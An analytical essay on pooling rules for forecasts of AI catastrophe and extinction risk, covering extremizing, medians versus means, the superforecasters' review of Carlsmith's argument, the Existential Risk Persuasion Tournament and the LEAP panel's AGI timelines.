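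Overconfidence among individual forecasters is a reason to extremize less. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasts of 100% made early in the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time. Extremizing makes such errors worse, so the best exponent depends on both how overconfident the forecasters are and what they know.

Powell, Satopää and colleagues point out in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* that extremizing also can't give extra weight to a well-informed minority. Their alternative checks whether the distribution is lopsided because a small group's forecasts lie far from the rest. If so, it moves the aggregate towards or away from that group, depending on whether such minorities were right on past questions. This improved accuracy on geopolitical and general-knowledge questions. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are often lopsided too, with a few people far above the others,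 but there are no resolved questions about catastrophe to show whether those few deserve more weight.

### How much to extremize

On geopolitical questions, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, estimated that the best value of d lay between 1.161 and 3.921. This is a wide range, especially for small probabilities:

| Aggregate before extremizing | d = 1.161 | d = 1.73 | d = 3.921 |
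|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73% | 81% | 97% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 2.2% | 0.018% |
| 1% | 0.48% | 0.035% | 0.0000015% |

The middle column uses the exponent from Neyman and Roughgarden's theoretical work, which depends only on the number of forecasters, n:

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2)/(n² − n − 1)

The formula gives 1.29 for two forecasters, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and approaches √3, about 1.73, as the group grows. Neyman and Roughgarden derived it by imagining an adversary who distributes information among the forecasters to make the aggregate as bad as possible, provided that their information is substitutable. The formula limits how bad the adversary can make the aggregate.

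It avoids fitting d to past outcomes, but Neyman and Roughgarden derived it for estimates of quantities, and Sevilla applied it to log odds. Neyman thinks the exponent should ultimately come from data, and suspects that groups whose forecasts are close together need less extremizing because they probably share more information.

The range from 1.161 to 3.921 has the opposite weakness, because it was fitted to questions whose answers were already known, as were the exponents that Sevilla first tried on Metaculus data.

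AI Impacts also reports a stronger doubt from an unnamed expert, who said that later data suggested the extremizing algorithm's success in the tournament had been a fluke. AI Impacts gives no data for this, so it is weak evidence, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose 90% is exactly the right forecast and extremizing changes it to 95%. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, the change improves the score by 0.0075 nine times out of ten and worsens it by 0.0925 the tenth time. This worsens the score on average, but over 100 independent questions of this kind, extremizing would still improve the overall score about one time in five.

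Confident forecasters did badly on at least one question in the tournament. The question, from 2011, was whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at around 20% and gradually lowered their estimates. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

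The theoretical exponent improved scores on Metaculus without any fitting, which is evidence against the fluke theory. But the improvement might only mean that the Metaculus community was underconfident, which would be weak evidence about other groups.

### What extremizing does to a 1% risk

The usual formula pushes any forecast below 50% towards zero. With d = 1.73, it turns a 1% forecast of catastrophe into 0.035%, or about 1 in 2,900, and with the highest fitted exponent, into about 1 in 67 million (see table). IARPA's organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so the formula's success in their tournament is little reason to trust such a large adjustment at 1%.

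Extremizing away from 50% may also move forecasts in the wrong direction. In Sevilla's test, extremizing away from the base rate worked better, and Satopää and Ungar prefer it on theoretical grounds. They argue that if it rains on 20% of days, an average forecast of 30% should move up rather than down towards zero.

When forecasters put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, the extremized forecast depends on where they started. If they started at 0.1% and the arguments raised their estimate to 1%, extremizing away from 0.1% with d = 1.73 gives 5.2%. If they started at 10% and the arguments lowered their estimate to 1%, extremizing away from 10% with the same d gives 0.17%. The first result is about thirty times the second, and there is no base rate to show which starting point is right.

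Sometimes the aggregate should become less extreme. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* tested a pooling method that can move the average forecast towards or away from the base rate. Across several data sets, it moved the average towards the base rate in 18% to 73% of cases. This happened more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others below it, which could easily be true of forecasts about AI.

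### The 2023 review of Carlsmith's argument

Good Judgment used a much simpler pooling rule in its best-known project on AI risk, in which superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's argument about existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Carlsmith, whose six-step model Bates used in "Dissolving AI Risk", had estimated a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract for the review.

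Twenty-one superforecasters, 10 with AI expertise and 11 without, first worked alone in 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts. Everyone could make final updates in May 2023. Good Judgment published the medians and quartiles of everyone's latest forecasts.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith | Reviewers working alone, 2022 | Full group, May 2023 |
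|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is feasible to build advanced AI that can plan and understand its situation | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than attractive ones that will | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
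| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Overall probability reported** | **5%** | **0.3%** | **1%** |
| The six figures multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' May medians for the first three premises gives 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three, the same calculation gives 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. The superforecasters mostly expected people to contain the damage, even if dangerous systems were built. Carlsmith did not move far towards their figure, partly because the written arguments were unpersuasive and partly because the last premise is largely a question of ethics, where a forecasting record is less relevant.

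The last two rows of the table differ because multiplying the median forecasts for each premise can give a different result from taking the median of each forecaster's product. Suppose three forecasters give two premises the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5). The median for each premise is 0.5, and multiplying these gives 0.25. But the forecasters' products are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.25, with a median of 0.09. The product of the medians can also be the lower number. With (0.9, 0.4), (0.4, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.4), it is 0.16, while the median of the products is 0.36.

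In the first round, 20 of the 21 reviewers gave a number for every premise. Multiplying each person's six answers and taking the median of the products gives about 0.14%, but multiplying the median answers for the six premises gives 0.9%, more than six times as much.

Some reviewers' overall estimates also differed from the product of their own answers. One gave 15% overall, although that person's six answers multiply to 0.4%. The survey included a question about this possibility because people may give overly moderate probabilities at each step, which makes their product too low. In May, the overall median was five times the product of the premise medians. The public spreadsheet lists individual answers only from the first round, so it doesn't show how much of that gap arose because the product of medians can differ from the median of the products, and how much arose because reviewers gave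 overall estimates that differed from their own products.

Carlsmith also corrected the first-round data. One reviewer had answered every question twice, using two definitions of "strategic awareness", which distorted the median. Carlsmith averaged the two sets of answers so that the reviewer counted once. For another reviewer, the data listed several forecasts of 0.01% where the written review gave no answer or only an upper limit, such as "less than 0.5%".

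The choice of pooling rule probably mattered far more than these corrections. Eighteen reviewers gave a single number for the overall risk in the first round. Their median was about 0.25%, which the spreadsheet rounds to 0.3%, and their arithmetic mean was 2.6%. The geometric mean of odds was zero because one reviewer's figure was 0.0%. Without that reviewer, it was 0.17%.

The superforecasters' answers implied a higher risk when the question was broader. Their median forecasts were a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying these medians, with the same caution as before, gives 2.4%. This is more than double their answer to Carlsmith's six-step version, but this question allows an extra 130 years for the catastrophe to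 happen.

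## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: medians, means and the reported risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields related to human survival. Both groups answered the same questions, and FRI published a separate aggregate for each. Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's argument, by contrast, used only superforecasters.

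Participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts and written arguments in teams. FRI offered prizes for good arguments to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. A single figure for the whole tournament would have hidden this split and depended on how many people FRI recruited from each side.

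FRI's headline figures are medians. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with FRI, set their forecasts beside those of the superforecasters:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humans die within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
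| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remain) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, it is 200 times the superforecasters', though both medians are tiny.

Medians from separate questions need not be consistent with one another, as with Metaculus' grouped questions. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other natural causes add up to about 0.47%. Their median for extinction from any cause was 1%, and the experts' was 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Causes outside these four categories may explain some of the difference between 0.47% and 1%, but medians can produce a gap like this without them.

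### What other pooling rules give

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, applied several pooling rules to the AI-extinction forecasts of all participants, superforecasters and experts together. Grilo first turned each person's risk by 2100, p, into a constant annual risk over the 78 years from 2023:

annual risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/78)

The annual figures below are Grilo's, and the right-hand column converts them back:

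| Pooling rule | Annual risk | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.00548% | about 0.4% |
| Median | 0.0129% | about 1% |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.120% | between 3.5% and 8.9% |

The annual arithmetic mean is about 22 times the geometric mean of odds. Part of that gap comes from using annual risks, which exaggerate the influence of the highest forecasts, and the arithmetic mean depends mostly on those forecasts. The highest forecast in the data was about 92% by 2100, or 3.19% a year. A forecast a tenth as high, 9.2% by 2100, is only 0.12% a year, about one twenty-sixth of the highest annual figure.

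The median converts back directly because the conversion keeps the forecasts in the same order. The geometric mean of odds converts back almost exactly because most of the forecasts are small. The annual arithmetic mean only sets limits on the mean risk by 2100. That risk would be 8.9% if everyone had given the same annual risk of 0.120%, and any disagreement lowers it. It would be lowest, at about 3.5%, if a few people had given a 92% risk by 2100 and everyone else almost zero.

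For forecasts covering the whole period, the arithmetic mean is therefore between 8 and 21 times the geometric mean of odds. The medians for superforecasters and AI experts differ by a factor of eight, so the choice of pooling rule can matter at least as much as the choice of group. Individual forecasts differed by much more than either of these, ranging from about one in a million to 37% even without the top and bottom 5%. Grilo concluded that a reader's own optimism or pessimism matters much more than the pooling rule.

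Seven of the 163 forecasts were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. Any one of them would have made the geometric mean of odds zero, as one forecast did in the review of Carlsmith's argument. Grilo dropped all seven from every aggregate, arguing that nobody can be infinitely confident that humans will survive. Grilo supposed that these forecasters meant an astronomically small number.

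That is probably right, but dropping the zeros removes the most sceptical 4% of participants, and the geometric mean of odds is sensitive to what replaces the zeros. Replacing each zero with one in a million would lower the geometric mean from about 0.4% to 0.3%, and using one in 100 billion, the lowest forecast above zero, would lower it to about 0.2%. The arithmetic mean would fall by only about 4% in either case. The median would move down three or four places in the ordering, whichever tiny number replaced the zeros. This is a good reason to report medians first when some people enter zero and others 92%.

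A median is still sensitive to who answers. Of the 88 superforecasters who gave a forecast on AI extinction, 78 also completed a survey after the tournament. The median of those 78 people's tournament forecasts was 0.225%, about 40% lower than the median for all 88. Among the AI experts, the median fell from 3% to 2% when the group shrank from 29 to 21.

The wording of a question can matter even more. titotal recounts in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, FRI gave respondents from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold change. No pooling rule can correct for a wording effect that all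 respondents share, though the tournament's participants may be less affected by wording than the public, since many of them had practice with probabilities.

### Rewarding predictions of other people's forecasts

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are badly suited to questions about human extinction, because feedback is slow and good short-run substitutes are hard to find.

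For dates after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the experts. They were scored on how close those predictions were, so someone who put the risk of extinction at 10% but predicted medians of 0.5% for superforecasters and 4% for AI experts would have scored well. The hope is that if the others are trying to get the right answer, the best way to predict their forecasts is to think hard about the question.

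Within both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. Taking only the top fifth of each group changes the medians for 2100 as follows:

| Event caused by AI | All superforecasters | Top fifth (16 people) | All AI experts | Top fifth (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |

The gap between the groups' extinction forecasts shrinks from eightfold to less than threefold. This is weaker evidence for the lower figures than it seems, because the median of five experts is just one person's forecast and the selection has a more basic problem.

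Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups predicted experts about equally well. Hadshar concedes that superforecasters may have this advantage because they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. If so, a high score partly measures familiarity with the group, and choosing experts by this score favours those who know how superforecasters think.

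The selection may also favour one side of the argument. In their 2025 article, Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Such people would get poor reciprocal scores, so taking the top fifth would remove many of the highest forecasts, whether or not they were well founded. Karger and colleagues interpret the finding as a sign that these participants were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. They also note that the same people made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, when forecasts could be checked sooner.

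Some evidence suggests that people with high reciprocal scores also make more accurate short-range forecasts. That would be a reason to prefer the top fifth's lower figures if accurate short-range forecasters also tended to give lower estimates of long-run risk. FRI was later able to test whether they did.

### The questions that resolved by 2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), compares these outcomes with the forecasts. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, a large gain, but the median did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events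 that didn't happen.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. On AI, both did badly, and superforecasters did worse. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
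| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. All four outcomes reflect the same surprise, how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If they had been independent, the ratios would have multiplied to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, enough to justify listening mostly to them about AI.

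It is also evidence about the speed of progress, but differing views on speed explain only part of the disagreement about extinction. In the survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. This assumption narrows the gap from ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement must be about what happens after AGI arrives, as it was in the review of Carlsmith's argument.

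FRI then compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their forecasts of long-run risk, and found correlations close to zero. Weighting people by their short-run record, as Good Judgment's tournament algorithm did, would probably have made little difference to the reported risk. The result also weakens the case for the top fifth's low figures, because people who were better at short-range forecasting did not tend to see less risk.

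With only 38 questions, a modest relationship could have gone unnoticed. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts gave it 9%.

### The expert panel and its 2026 timelines

The tournament's risk figures date from October 2022, when participants stopped updating them. FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. It started in June 2025, and FRI plans to run it for three years.

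*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys, with 339 experts. It reports medians by default, but uses the arithmetic mean when people divide 100% among several scenarios, because the means still add up to 100%.

For dates and quantities, LEAP forecasters also give their 25th and 75th percentiles, which show how unsure each person is. This partly addresses the complaint that a Metaculus median doesn't show whether a forecaster is confident or guessing. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, and gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

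Murphy and colleagues combine these answers into a pooled distribution, which represents the outcomes that the average expert predicts. Across all such questions, 49% of the variation came from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. For example, a quarter of the experts thought that AI-discovered drugs would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

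Some LEAP questions have no objective test, so they resolve by what the panel says later. A forecast of how many panelists will choose an answer is easily confused with the probability that the answer is true. The Forecasting Research Institute itself revised its report of one such question after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The latest forecasts of AGI also depend on the panel's future opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

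The median expert put the probability at 80% and, assuming it happens, gave 2050 as the median year. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These dates are not directly comparable with a Metaculus headline date, because they assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' 80% chance that it does by the 50% chance that it then arrives by 2050 gives an overall chance of 40%. The experts' upper quartile was 2065, so interpolating between the two years gives an even overall chance of AGI by around 2057, if the medians are treated as one person's views.

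In 2022, superforecasters were more sceptical about AI than experts, but they now expect AGI slightly sooner. This may be partly because LEAP's expert panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers. But superforecasters have also changed their minds. On a scale of technological impact that runs up to 10, those who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their average forecast for AI in 2040 by 0.39, while experts who answered in both years raised theirs by 0.20. New participants can't explain these increases, though they might explain shifts on Metaculus.

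Even the updated forecasts may be too cautious. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, respondents forecast the length of software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.
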